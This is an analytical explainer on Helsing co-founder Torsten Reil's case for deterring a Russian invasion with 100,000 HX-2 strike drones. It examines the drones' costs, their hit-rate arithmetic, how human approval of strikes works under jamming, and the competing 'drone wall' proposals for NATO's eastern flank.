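# Torsten Reil's case for deterring Russia with mass-produced autonomous drones

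## Who Torsten Reil is and what Helsing makes

Torsten Reil is co-founder and co-chief executive of Helsing, a Munich company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) software, drones and aircraft for European armed forces. Since December 2024 he has argued that Europe can deter a Russian land invasion by holding very large numbers of strike drones; his best-known figure is 100,000. A strike drone, or loitering munition, is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead, searches for a target and destroys itself in hitting it. Reil draws most of his lessons from the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, in which both sides use such drones.

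### Oxford, video games and Crimea

Reil left an Oxford doctorate in biology in 2001 to start a software company, NaturalMotion, and sold it 13 years later to the American games firm Zynga for $527 million, according to Contrary Research. NaturalMotion began by simulating creatures whose bodies obeyed the laws of physics, with neural networks controlling their movements. Film studios used the technology for effects in *The Lord of the Rings* and *Harry Potter*, and it went into the video games *Grand Theft Auto IV* and *V*. The business still grew slowly, so Reil took a risk and had the company make its own games. One of them, *CSR Racing* for the iPhone, became a hit. Reil told this story on the venture-capital podcast 20VC in December 2024. Recall's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024) is a machine-made summary of the interview.

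Reil says he started Helsing partly because Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the year of the sale to Zynga. In his account, a government with territorial ambitions had seized land without serious consequences from Europe or the wider West, and another attempt was only a matter of time. He founded the company in March 2021 with Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler. He recalls that the three expected two great shocks, a Russian invasion of Ukraine and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Reil gave this account almost three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it carries some hindsight, but the company does predate that invasion by eleven months.

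Scherf, now co-chief executive with Reil, had been a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and spent two years as a special adviser in the German defence ministry. Köhler, a machine-learning engineer who is now Helsing's president, had worked on AI for healthcare and noticed that much the same methods could be used to spot drones. At first, European venture capitalists "didn't want to touch defence", Reil recalled in Resilience Media's *Helsing CEO Torsten Reil Urges Europe to Build for Defence Tech Sovereignty* (2025). Helsing raised €8.5 million in its first round, and then €100 million from Prima Materia, the investment firm of Spotify's founder Daniel Ek.

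Helsing's founders pledged to sell only to democracies. Reil said on 20VC that the company starts with *The Economist*'s democracy index, which is enough to decide on countries at the top and bottom, and debates the ones in the middle. He said other decisions, such as whether to write software for strike drones, needed the same kind of internal debate.

### How a software company came to build drones

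Coulter (2026) reports in *Helsing raises $1.8bn backed by Goldman and Lightspeed* that Helsing first sold battlefield software and moved into hardware later. One of its early contracts, with the Swedish manufacturer Saab, was for AI in the electronic-warfare version of the Eurofighter jet. Explaining the move into hardware on 20VC, Reil said that software can multiply what an existing aircraft or gun does, but in some areas it needs hardware to carry it. Most Western drone makers built small numbers of expensive machines, and Helsing could find none able to supply the quantities it wanted.

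So the company decided to make its own drones, moving complexity from the hardware into the software. Because the code handles navigation and aiming, the airframe can be simpler, which makes it cheaper and quicker to build in quantity. Code costs almost nothing to copy, while an expensive sensor or finely machined part adds to the cost of every drone. That matters a great deal for a weapon that flies once.

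The first result was the HF-1, a strike drone with a plywood fuselage that Helsing makes with Ukrainian companies. Germany paid for 4,000 for Ukraine, and Janes (2025) found 600 listed in the German government's aid update of 14 January 2025. Helsing unveiled the HF-1's successor, the HX-2, on 2 December 2024 and agreed early in 2025 to supply Ukraine with 6,000 of them.

Helsing has widened its product range quickly since. It bought the German light-aircraft maker Grob in June 2025 and that September showed the CA-1 Europa, a four-tonne uncrewed combat jet. Sprenger (2026) reported in *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia’s fast-flying Geran drones* that in October 2026 the company offered two missiles for shooting down fast attack drones, at under $100,000 a shot. In November it introduced Clarity, command software that Resilience Media described as a competitor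 to Maven, the AI system that the American company Palantir supplies to the US military. Reil's argument about a land invasion, however, concerns the HX-2.

### The HX-2

According to Shephard Media's *Details revealed on new UAS munition destined for Ukraine*, the HX-2 weighs 12 kg, measures 1.12 metres and carries a 4.5 kg warhead at up to 250 km/h. It has two sets of X-shaped wings and four electric motors. A Ukrainian user named Karpyuk told the German broadcaster DW that the forward-facing motors make it faster and more agile than Russia's Lancet, which has a single motor at the back. Crews can launch it from a catapult or a vehicle-mounted box, and fit different warheads for tanks and for softer targets.

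At the launch, Helsing (2024) gave the range as up to 100 km. The following July, Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict* quoted Scherf describing a "40–100 km capability". Helsing also promised a "significantly lower unit cost than conventional systems", but did not name a price or specify those systems. Calibre Defence's *HX-2* interpreted them as anti-tank guided missiles or other long-range precision weapons, in which case the drone could still be fairly expensive.

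Most of the AI on board is there to deal with jamming, which blocks a drone's satellite navigation or its radio link to the operator. Reil said on 20VC that there is a jamming station every few kilometres on the Ukrainian front. The HX-2's computer can navigate without satellites by recognising landmarks and comparing them with a stored map. It can also find the target and steer the final dive without a pilot.

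Köhler described an attack to journalists in a briefing reported in UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. Another sensor, usually a reconnaissance drone or a spotter, finds a target. The HX-2 receives the target's coordinates and a short description, such as a main battle tank in position. The operator orders the launch, and the drone flies to the area and looks for something that fits the description. The operator then confirms that it has found the right target, and the drone attacks without further help.

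Helsing describes this as having an operator "on the loop", a phrase that normally means a person supervises a weapon and can intervene. The procedure Köhler laid out is stricter because a person has to approve each attack, which most specialists would call a human *in* the loop. Scherf likewise promised "full human control and oversight" at the launch. But the approval has to reach the drone by radio when it is already near the target, where jamming is likely to be heaviest. The AI removes the need for continuous steering, and a brief signal is easier to get through than a live video feed, but the drone still needs some link so that a person can approve the attack.

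Köhler said Helsing had destroyed about 30 drones a week for roughly two years, some 3,000 aircraft in all, while teaching its software to fly. The flights mainly supplied data for a simulator, where the software could practise under far more conditions than a test range offers. He said it takes 3,000 to 4,000 test flights to calibrate a system properly, and singled out the last three seconds of an attack, when the drone is diving at speed, the wind near the ground differs from the wind higher up, the target may be moving, and there is no time to correct a mistake. The method is somewhat like the one behind NaturalMotion's simulated creatures, though Reil conceded on 20VC that some things only show up in real hardware, particularly in a war zone.

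### Altra, the software that links the drones

Altra is the software that finds targets for the HX-2. Helsing's *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform* presents it as a link between sensors, artillery and drones. Altra combines live data from reconnaissance drones, human spotters and other sources into one picture of the targets, shown on a ground station or handheld device. It then suggests which weapon to use against each target. The operator can time several drones to arrive together, or send more than the defences can stop, a tactic called saturation.

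Several HX-2s can form a swarm under one operator this way. Much of the drone flying in Ukraine still requires one pilot per aircraft, and Reil predicted on 20VC that the shift to one operator for several drones could come as early as 2025. In a Janes report on Altra's integration with a Danish-built command system, Scherf described the aim as "less operators and more drones". Maxwell Adams, a product director at Helsing, claimed in the same report that missions could run ten times faster. He was comparing them with a slow method, in which one operator flies one drone and reviews the imagery after it lands.

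The number of drones one person can handle depends on how strikes are approved. If the operator must check every target before each strike, twenty drones arriving together require twenty decisions at once. Helsing can shorten each decision with a better display or let one approval cover more than one drone, but the second option would loosen the human control that Scherf promised.

### Money and ownership

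Helsing sells the weapons that Reil wants European governments to buy. An order for 100,000 HX-2s would be more than sixteen times the 6,000 that Helsing agreed to build for Ukraine. The company also depends on later orders because it develops weapons with private money before any state has ordered them, as Industriemagazin's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie* describes. This doesn't make Reil wrong, but his numbers need checking against sources other than Helsing.

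In July 2026 investors put a further $1.8 billion into Helsing at a valuation of $18 billion. A year earlier the company had been valued at about €12 billion. Helsing (2026) listed Dragoneer, Lightspeed, JPMorganChase, the growth-equity arm of Goldman Sachs and the Canada Pension Plan's investment board among the investors. Prima Materia remains a shareholder, and Ek co-chairs the board with Tom Enders, a former head of Airbus.

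Helsing argues that Europe should own the technology that defends it, and its list of investors is slightly at odds with that argument. The company calls itself "predominantly European-owned" but, as The Next Web's *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* (2026) pointed out, gives no figure. Reil said in May that the European share was still about 80 percent, but the round then grew from a reported $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion.

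### Denial, punishment and precise mass

Reil's case uses a distinction that the American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew in 1959 between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. Punishment means threatening to hurt an attacker afterwards, as nuclear powers do when they promise to retaliate. The threat is only as good as the defender's will to carry it out. Denial means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail, for example by building up a stock of drones meant to destroy an invading army. It depends on whether the weapons would stop the attack and whether the other side believes this before the war.

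The other idea is precise mass, meaning weapons that are both accurate and cheap enough to use in very large numbers. Armies have long had to choose between guided missiles, which are accurate but too expensive to buy in bulk, and unguided shells, which are plentiful but mostly miss. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, popularised the term in "Battles of Precise Mass", an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in autumn 2024. He argued that commercial manufacturing, cheap guidance and AI were ending this trade-off. Reil was using the phrase on 20VC within weeks, and Scherf used a variant, "precision mass", for the launch of the HX-2.

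### Where Reil has made his case

Reil has set out his views piecemeal, in interviews, on conference stages and in a post on social media:

- 11 December 2024: in 20VC's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024), the fullest version, he covers Crimea, jamming, saturation and the need for strike drones in the thousands or tens of thousands.
- 18 February 2025: a post on X, which Wccftech (2025) reproduced, raises the number to 100,000 HX-2s.
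- By early May 2025: the *Financial Times* runs an interview with him under the headline "We have to be prepared". The notes to FT Tech Tonic's *Future weapons* (2025) direct listeners to it.
- July 2025: he and Scherf host Helsing's first press day, the subject of Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025).
- October 2025: at the Resilience Conference he says that drone incursions into Poland and Estonia have sharpened minds, and that Europe must decide for itself "what degree of autonomy" it will accept in weapons.
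- 21 October 2025: at a London summit he warns of a bubble and expects 80 percent of Europe's defence start-ups to fail, as reported in Bloomberg's *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025).
- 20 February 2026: in Table.Media's *Helsing* (2026) he discusses the first flight of the CA-1 jet, which the company wants ready for operations in 2029.
- May 2026: he gives the 80 percent figure for European ownership.

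The argument about a land invasion thus comes mainly from the podcast and the post, which appeared ten weeks apart in the winter of 2024–25. The figure of 100,000 is Reil's, but his colleagues supplied other parts of the argument. At the launch of the HX-2, Köhler called the drone a "counter invasion shield" if deployed along borders at scale. Scherf tied it to NATO's eastern flank, the member states closest to Russia and Belarus, and he, not Reil, was the guest on *Future weapons*.

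## Reil's argument that large numbers of cheap drones would deter an invasion

### Russia's tanks and Europe's shortages

Reil's case begins with Russian rearmament. Resilience Media reported that he told journalists at Helsing's press day in July 2025 that Putin "refurbishes or makes I think about 1500 tanks every year". He said most of them went into storage, and that Europe had to assume Putin meant to use them somewhere, "probably not in Ukraine".

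General Christopher Cavoli, then head of the US European Command, had given the Senate the same number three months earlier. He expected Russian industry to "roll out 1,500 tanks" in 2025, compared with about 135 a year in the United States. According to *Russia will be able to fight for at least 2 more years* (2025), that total apparently combines restored, modernised and newly made tanks. If so, an overhauled T-62 from the 1960s would count the same as a new T-90M.

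Estimates that leave out the lighter overhauls are much lower. In *Red Star Rising?*, Connolly (2026) puts the number of new and deeply modernised tanks at 300 to 500 a year. The US European Command, which Cavoli had led, funded that study. Conflict Intelligence Team, an open-source investigation group, thinks T-90M production may have passed 200 a year by 2024 and could be approaching 250 to 300. Connolly cites the team's work, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

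Reil's claim about storage is harder to support. Cavoli also said that Russia had lost about 3,000 tanks in the previous year, twice the expected output, which would leave none to store. Connolly says the depots are emptying. Before the invasion, analysts commonly estimated that Russia had 6,000 to 8,000 tanks in total. By early 2026 Connolly's estimate was 4,000 to 5,000, with about 3,000 in active service. A ceasefire would stop the losses, but at 300 to 500 a year Russia would still need three to five years to add 1,500 good tanks. Connolly still expects Russia to be able to threaten NATO's eastern flank in 2030, so the threat Reil describes is real, but it is probably growing more slowly than he suggested.

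Helsing's founders said at the press day that "we lack mass, both in terms of soldiers and hardware", and concluded that Europe needs technology with ten or a hundred times the impact. They were also thinking about time, since allied tanks might take days or weeks to reach a country under attack, while troops already there could launch a large drone strike very quickly. This speed matters if Russia plans to seize some territory before reinforcements arrive and then dare NATO to take it back.

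### The price of a drone and the price of a tank

A German order implies a price of roughly €63,000 per HX-2 drone. According to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, the parliament's budget committee approved about €270 million for 4,300 drones on 25 February 2026. The real unit price could be different, since AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026) described the number of drones as unspecified, and the money may also pay for launchers, ground stations or training.

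At an illustrative price of €3 million, a new tank costs as much as about 48 HX-2s. Even if only one drone in ten hit its target, each hit would cost about €630,000, and Russia would usually lose trained crew along with the tank. The exchange looks much less favourable if the target is an old T-62 from a depot.

Much cheaper drones are also available. Karpyuk, the Ukrainian soldier who praised the HX-2's motors to DW, had earlier complained about the price of the plywood HF-1. Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones* quotes him as saying it cost €16,700, when a similar drone cost no more than €2,200. At the German price of €63,000, one HX-2 costs at least as much as 28 of the €2,200 drones. Scherf said that Ukrainians considered the HX-2 "very economical", according to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, but he also said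 that Helsing made no profit on it in Ukraine. At the German price, the HX-2 is worth buying mainly for targets that cheap drones can't reach at all or can't reach through jamming.

### Saturation, jamming and onboard AI

According to Recall's summary of his 20VC appearance, Reil said that cheap weapons are making expensive ones hard to use. A much cheaper missile can bring down a million-pound drone, and a cheap drone can destroy a tank or a howitzer. He applied the same economics to countermeasures, arguing that if the enemy has a good chance of stopping one drone, the solution is to send five. He suggested that saturation could solve almost every problem of this kind.

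Building more drones does not by itself solve the problem of jamming, however. Five remotely piloted drones need five pilots and five radio links, and one jammer may cut all the links at once. This is why Reil wants the AI on board the drones. Having one operator control several drones also helps an army that is short of soldiers.

Some evidence from Ukraine indicates that drones can make an attacker give up armour. ISW's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* (2025) reports that Russian forces near Pokrovsk largely abandoned armoured vehicles after a series of successful drone strikes in the winter of 2023–24. But they continued the offensive. Russia began to use motorcycles more widely, and the Ukrainians typically used one drone on each. That is sustainable with cheap drones but would be a very wasteful use of HX-2s. If an invasion force came in small groups, on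 light vehicles or on foot, counting Russian tanks would also greatly underestimate the number of targets.

### What 100,000 drones could hit

Reil gave his best-known figure on 18 February 2025, when he wrote on X that 100,000 HX-2 drones would "deter a land invasion of Europe once and for all" and that Helsing was ready to make them. American and Russian officials had just discussed ending the war in Ukraine, with neither Ukraine nor the EU present. At the German price, the drones would cost about €6.3 billion.

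Neither Reil nor Helsing has published a model that explains the figure, or why it is higher than the one he gave in December. In an exchange that Wccftech reproduced, one user replied, "Yeah right, 100K 12kg drones will do it". The following calculation, which is not Reil's, illustrates what would have to be true for his claim to hold.

Let $p$ be the probability that a single drone disables its target. This has to cover everything from a successful launch to a warhead that does enough damage. If the drones succeed or fail independently of one another, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

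$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table shows how many drones a commander would have to send at once for a 90 percent chance of success. Each drone costs about €63,000.

| Chance of success per drone | Drones per target | Targets covered by 100,000 drones | Cost per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 100,000 | €63,000 |
| 0.37 | 5 | 20,000 | €315,000 |
| 0.2 | 11 | about 9,100 | €690,000 |
| 0.1 | 22 | about 4,500 | €1.4 million |

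Five drones are therefore enough only if each has a better than one-in-three chance of hitting its target. Militarnyi's *WELT* reports a hit rate of about 35 percent for the HX-2 in Ukraine, while Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* reports more than 90 percent in German tests.

Connolly estimates that Russia has 19,000 to 21,000 armoured vehicles, including the 4,000 to 5,000 tanks. 100,000 drones could cover roughly all of this armour at $p = 0.37$, but roughly only the tanks at $p = 0.1$. On this very simple view, Reil's number is not absurd, and Russia couldn't send all of its armour against NATO anyway.

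An army could also make its stock last longer by firing one drone at a time and checking the result. At $p = 0.1$ it would then need ten drones per success on average, rather than 22. That takes longer, and something other than the drone has to check the result, because the HX-2 can't detect whether a target is already destroyed, according to a Ukrainian commander quoted in DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The calculation also leaves out drones that are too far from the fighting to be useful and drones that Russia destroys on the ground.

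The biggest weakness is the assumption that the drones fail independently. If there is a 30 percent chance that jamming defeats every drone in the salvo, and each drone otherwise has a 37 percent chance as before, five drones succeed 63 percent of the time instead of 90. Twenty-two drones, or even a thousand, can't do better than 70 percent, because 30 percent of the time they all fail together. More drones make up for individual failures, such as a broken motor or a missed dive, but they don't help much against a jammer that works on all of them.

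Onboard AI is meant to reduce that shared risk, so Reil's argument depends on it as much as on the number of drones. But the software can also create shared risks. If thousands of drones run the same code, camouflage that fools one may fool the rest, and low cloud can hide landmarks from every camera in the area. An army could limit this by mixing models from different manufacturers, though that would make mass production somewhat less simple than Reil wants.

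### Nets, interceptors and Russia's own drones

Russian and Ukrainian soldiers protect against drones by hanging nets over roads and fitting metal cages to vehicles. These defenses cost very little, and they lower $p$ for every drone that arrives. Sending several drones is reasonable where the first can tear a hole for the next, but an army that has to do this everywhere will use up its drones much faster.

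Interceptors pose a different problem because they can run out. A battery that never misses and has four interceptors ready to fire will stop drones that arrive one at a time, if it has time to reload between them. If five arrive together, one will get through. This is saturation in the strict sense, and the formula above does not account for it because each extra drone now improves the others' chances.

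The price of Russia's interceptors matters a great deal. Helsing's own anti-drone missiles cost under $100,000 each, Sprenger reported, and an HX-2 drone costs about $74,000 at the exchange rate in AFP's report. If Russia had to use missiles that cost close to $100,000, it could spend more on each interception than Europe spent on the drone. With much cheaper interceptors, Russia would spend less than Europe, so it has a strong incentive to develop them.

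Russia can also send drones in large numbers, as Reil himself said on 20VC. He noted that Iran had licensed the Shahed to Russia for production, that the software in Russia's Lancet was improving, and that tanks and artillery were poorly suited to stopping either drone. He sees this as a reason to buy drones, but it also means that European drone crews would have to work under attack. Connolly describes how Russia mixes missiles, cheap drones and decoys to overwhelm air defences, and expects more decoys by 2030. Russia could use the same method against drone depots, which Helsing's staff expect it to hit in the first hours of a war.

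If both sides have enough drones, moving in the open becomes dangerous for everyone. Reil expects parts of the battlefield to become no-go zones for people. In general this should favour the defender, who only has to stop the other side from advancing. But it would favour Russia if Russian troops seized a strip of territory first, because NATO would then have to counterattack across the same kind of ground. The argument therefore depends on the speed that Helsing's founders emphasise. The drones would have to be near the border, with crews and permission to fire, before the invasion began.

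Even a good estimate of how many vehicles the drones could destroy wouldn't show whether they would deter an attack. By late 2025 Russia had probably lost well over 4,000 tanks in Ukraine, about as many as it has left, and it was still fighting. Connolly warns against assuming that losses alone will force a change of policy. Reil could fairly answer that deterrence is meant to influence the decision to start a war, which a government makes before it has staked its reputation on winning. In that case, deterrence depends mainly on what Russian leaders believe about the drones, and they will judge the HX-2 largely by how it performs in Ukraine.

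"Once and for all" is the least defensible part of the claim. Helsing told DW that it was adapting the HX-2 to constantly changing Russian electronic warfare. A stockpile bought in one year would need new software, and probably some new hardware, to be as strong a deterrent a few years later. Whether drones can stop an army without support from artillery and air power is a separate question.

### Who approves the attack

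Reil said on 20VC that adversaries may take ethical shortcuts with autonomous weapons that democracies would refuse, which is one reason he wants democracies to lead in the technology. He was also concerned by the prospect of autonomous swarms. He wants Europe to decide for itself how much autonomy to accept. When armies use drones in mass, he reportedly favours a human on the loop, so nobody would have to approve each strike.

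At the press day, Simon Brünjes, who runs Helsing's land business, held to a stricter rule that a person must approve every attack, as in Köhler's account. If a drone loses contact, it aborts and flies back to the last point where it had a connection, and a person decides again. Brünjes had seen targets near the Ukrainian front that were close to kindergartens and civilian traffic, and he wanted a person to decide there.

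He then made an exception for a full-scale war with Russia or China. That would be "a different question", Resilience Media reported, because democracies might lose if they couldn't match an enemy without such scruples. The 100,000 drones are meant to deter a full-scale Russian invasion, so the rule that Helsing follows in Ukraine is weak evidence of how armies would use them if one happened.

Helsing also advertises that the HX-2 can "search for, re-identify and engage targets even without a signal", which seems to conflict with the drone turning back when it loses contact. Brünjes's answers in Odessa Journal's *Helsing boosts Ukraine's defense with delivery of 1,950 AI loitering munitions* mostly resolve this conflict. The drone returns if the link fails before the operator has ordered the strike, but the AI completes the attack if the link fails afterwards. Asked whether the drone could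 also find and strike a target with no contact, Brünjes replied "Technically yes", but said that Helsing was not providing this function to Ukrainian forces "at the moment". This is a software restriction that Helsing or a customer could later change.

One possible compromise is for an operator to approve a vehicle while the link still works and let the drone find it again inside the jammed area. Brünjes said the HX-2 can recognise a particular vehicle again from its appearance, position and direction of travel, and claimed 99.9 percent accuracy. A human would still approve the target, but the situation could change before the drone strikes, for example if a bus pulled up next to the vehicle.

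Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations has argued, in ECFR's *Autonomous weapons, AI are future of defence but require ethical debate*, that no human could control every drone in a swarm. She is right about steering the drones, but approving their attacks is less demanding. If an attack on 1,000 vehicles required one 30-second approval per vehicle, covering all the drones assigned to it, 25 operators could approve the whole attack in 20 minutes. Jamming could stop those approvals from reaching the drones, so it may be a bigger problem for human control than the number of drones.

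Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that such quick approvals would mean much. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Autonomy in Weapons Systems* argues that people must retain "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The University of Bonn's *Scenarios of Interaction* points out that the phrase calms public debate but often leaves unclear what makes control meaningful. An operator who has a few seconds and a poor picture, and who nearly always agrees with the software, formally satisfies Brünjes's rule.

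According to a 2025 interview in Nature, no specific legal framework covers autonomy in weapons, although the general laws of war apply, and an arms race could follow if governments fail to regulate. An expert whom the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung interviewed took a more moderate view, saying that armed forces needn't give up the technology but should first work out when, and how far, to hand decisions to machines. Pflueger, who opposed Germany's purchase of strike drones, complained that the government was skipping this step. He wrote that ethical criteria for use had been central to the German debate over armed drones in 2020 and 2021 but were missing from the debate over this purchase.

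Helsing already accepts more autonomy in air defence. Safronov (2026), in *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System*, reports that its new Contra system controls interceptors independently. Shooting down an uncrewed drone is a much easier case, since a correct hit kills nobody on board. NATO would be fighting an invasion on its own territory, in places like Lithuania, with its own citizens trying to get away on the same roads as the tanks. It could not count on what might be the next easiest case, a column of tanks in open country with no civilians for miles. The reason Brünjes gave for keeping a person in charge in Ukraine would apply there too.

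## Whether a barrier of drones could hold NATO's eastern border

### Scherf's drone wall

Gundbert Scherf applied Reil's argument to NATO's eastern border in March 2025, when he told the German news agency dpa that Europe could set up a "drone wall" there within a year (Dörges, *"Drone wall" possible within a year*, 2025). He put the border's length at 3,000 km and wanted tens of thousands of strike drones along it, with satellites and reconnaissance drones to find their targets.

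"Wall" is slightly misleading, because most of the drones would stay on the ground until Russia attacked. An HX-2 runs on a battery and flies only once, so it would wait near the border with its crew. Satellites would watch for troops gathering on the other side, and Helsing has partnered with the French company Loft Orbital to do this. Reconnaissance drones would then look for individual vehicles. According to Großwald's *Helsing Proposes HX-2 Drone Wall for NATO's Eastern Flank*, the satellite images would go straight into Altra, which can also time artillery fire to coincide with the drones. The attack would then proceed much as Köhler described.

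The drones' range matters as much as their number. Suppose Europe spread 30,000 HX-2s evenly along the border, ten to a kilometre, and kept them 30 km back. If they had a range of 100 km, the drones along about 190 km of border could reach a Russian column crossing at one point, so the defenders could use about 1,900 of them. With a range of 40 km, the low end of what Scherf has quoted, they could use only about 530. If one drone in ten disabled a vehicle, the defenders would disable 190 vehicles in the first case and 53 in the second.

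Nobody would spread the drones evenly along the border, because much of Finland's section is forest and planners worry more about places like the Suwałki Gap, the short stretch of Polish-Lithuanian border between Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. But drones massed there would be easier targets for Russian missiles, and they couldn't reach an attack on Estonia.

Scherf described the wall as an intelligent barrier that would fight enemy forces, let friendly troops through and possibly replace minefields. Minefields obstruct NATO's own counterattacks and can stay dangerous for years, but mines work without an operator, a radio link or good weather. According to the antimilitarist group IMI, the German military magazine *hartpunkt* objected in April 2025 that bad weather would disable the drone wall and leave the border unprotected.

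Scherf preferred drones to more tanks because he thought the debate was still "like the Cold War", with Europe counting Russian tanks, aircraft and ships and then spending heavily to get close to parity. He also argued that democracies can't or won't fight a war of attrition in which many people die. He said drones fight tanks at less than 1 percent of the cost, though at the German price one HX-2 costs about 2 percent as much as a €3 million tank.

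Scherf doesn't seem to have meant that drones could hold the border alone. In dpa's own English report, Hoffmann's *German AI boss*, he calls them a necessary supplement to tanks and artillery. IMI took the campaign for a drone wall to mean that most conventional equipment would become unnecessary, which is a stronger claim than Scherf made there.

*Abhängigkeit oder Selbstbehauptung* ("dependence or self-assertion"), a German policy paper by Enders, zu Fürstenberg and colleagues (2025), also called that month for a drone wall of several tens of thousands of combat drones along the eastern flank. Alongside the drones, it proposed air defence, modernised artillery and nuclear cooperation with France and Britain. Thomas Enders has sat on Helsing's supervisory board since 2022, according to German Foreign Policy's *The Drone Crisis (II)*. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg runs the European business of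 General Catalyst, which Helsing lists among its investors. The four authors wrote as private individuals, and the journal *Wirtschaftsdienst*'s notes on them don't mention Helsing. Because of Enders's and zu Fürstenberg's ties to Helsing, the paper shouldn't count as independent support for Scherf's plan.

### The EU's wall against drones

Most politicians who now talk about a drone wall mean a system for stopping Russian drones. Frank Sauer, a military expert at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, said in Meduza's *Would a ‘drone wall’ solve the E.U.’s Russian incursion problem?* (2025) that the term had changed meaning. Early in 2025, he said, politicians used it for a wall made of drones, which might, for example, counter a Russian tank attack on Lithuania.

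The second meaning is older. In May 2024 Lithuania's interior minister announced that six countries from Norway to Poland would watch their borders with drones and fixed equipment to intercept hostile drones and catch smugglers. In March 2025 the EU refused to fund a Baltic version, although the request was for only €12 million.

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Within hours, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a drone wall. Johnson (2025) notes in *Building Europe's Drone Wall* that NATO pilots shot at the drones with missiles costing more than €400,000 each, while a Shahed attack drone costs around $20,000. The wall is meant to stop drones more cheaply, with a network of sensors, jammers and interceptors.

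Governments disagreed about how soon a drone wall could work. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, said it wouldn't be possible in the next three or four years, and Latvia's prime minister answered that even three years wasn't fast enough, according to Defense One's *Inside Europe's crash effort to create a 'drone wall'*. Ulrike Franke thought the Commission's target of the end of 2027 was "ambitious, but not impossible", because armies already had many of the sensors.

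Complete coverage is not achievable. Alpine Shield, a British company that sells counter-drone equipment, estimated that 2,000 km of border would need more than 200 radar sites, because such radars typically detect small drones from only 3 to 10 km away. A commentator in *Europe's drone wall* (2025), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, pointed out that even Ukraine does not come close to intercepting every drone in Russia's nightly attacks.

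The Commission has since renamed the project the European Drone Defence Initiative and extended it to the whole EU. The plan no longer includes striking an invading army. In June 2026 IMI said the first stage would be operating in 2026 and the project would be complete in 2027.

Helsing's interceptors belong with this second kind of wall. The AD-1 Inferno has a jet engine and the AD-2 Ambush a solid-fuel rocket, and both are for drones and cruise missiles that electric interceptors are too slow to catch. They were still in testing when Helsing showed them in October 2026, though Safronov reported that the company had already signed a contract to supply Contra, the air-defence system that directs them. Contra runs on Altra, and Scherf said that the HX-2 should be integrated into a system like it. Helsing is therefore selling parts for both walls, and the two could support each other, since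 interceptors might protect the strike drones' depots.

### The American army's version

The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative is much closer to what Scherf proposed. US Army Europe and Africa, a command based in Wiesbaden, developed it after an April 2025 war game that simulated a Russian invasion. Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, who led the work, explained the concept in Manea (2026), *Interview with Sam Rosenberg*.

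Rosenberg expects that within about two years of a ceasefire in Ukraine, Russia will be able to gather more troops at the border than NATO keeps there. He worries most that Russia would seize a piece of territory before the alliance could agree on a response, and then use nuclear threats to keep it. He wants NATO to stop Russia from taking any ground in the first place, because the war in Ukraine has shown how hard it is to win ground back.

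The planners propose a belt of land with few soldiers, divided into three zones. In the detection zone, drones and ground sensors would find and track Russian forces. In the disruption zone, cheap attack drones would break up the advance. In the destruction zone, long-range artillery, missiles and longer-range drones would attack whatever is left. A shared data network would let one country fire at a target that another had detected.

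Rosenberg gives the drones a smaller role than Reil does. They would do much of the early fighting and reduce Russia's numerical advantage until NATO's soldiers could manoeuvre. He says the "true deterrent value" lies in this ability to manoeuvre and threaten something Russia values. NATO would keep its existing brigades and defence plans as they are. The initiative also includes a way to attack Russia's three main clusters of air defences and missiles in the region, which would otherwise delay NATO's reinforcements.

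By July 2026 parts of the barrier existed. Soldiers were testing manufacturers' equipment in training areas, and Poland and Romania had received American MEROPS interceptor drones. Poland was building bunkers and the Baltic states were installing sensors under their own programmes. The planners' top priority was still to build the data network in Poland and the Baltics, and work on common technical standards was at an early stage. European armies would run most of the barrier. Rosenberg considered industry the main obstacle, because NATO couldn't yet field cheap weapons in large numbers or replace them quickly enough.

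### The case for artillery, mines and aircraft

Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist, made the most detailed case against relying on drones in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, published in 2025. He points out that the Russian army is better defended against drones than any other. Its vehicles carry nets, cages and short-range jammers, and even briefly trained infantry learn to shoot at drones. Usually only a small fraction of the drones Ukraine launches reach their targets, and fewer still do decisive damage. Casualties among Ukrainian drone operators also rose quickly in the spring and summer of 2025, as Russian units found their hiding places and shelled or bombed them.

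Bronk is mostly writing about first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. The HX-2's onboard AI should make it harder to jam than these drones, and its longer range should keep its crew safer. But neither feature helps against nets or gunfire, and Bronk explicitly includes loitering munitions in his warning.

He also argues that drones kill as many Russians as they do because other weapons make the troops easier to hit. Minefields slow them down, while artillery, missiles and glide bombs force them to spread out. Without these weapons, Russia could protect itself from drones much more easily. This challenges Scherf's idea that drones could replace mines. A column that has to stop and clear a path is a far easier target than one driving at full speed, so it would make more sense to put the drones behind a minefield than in place of one.

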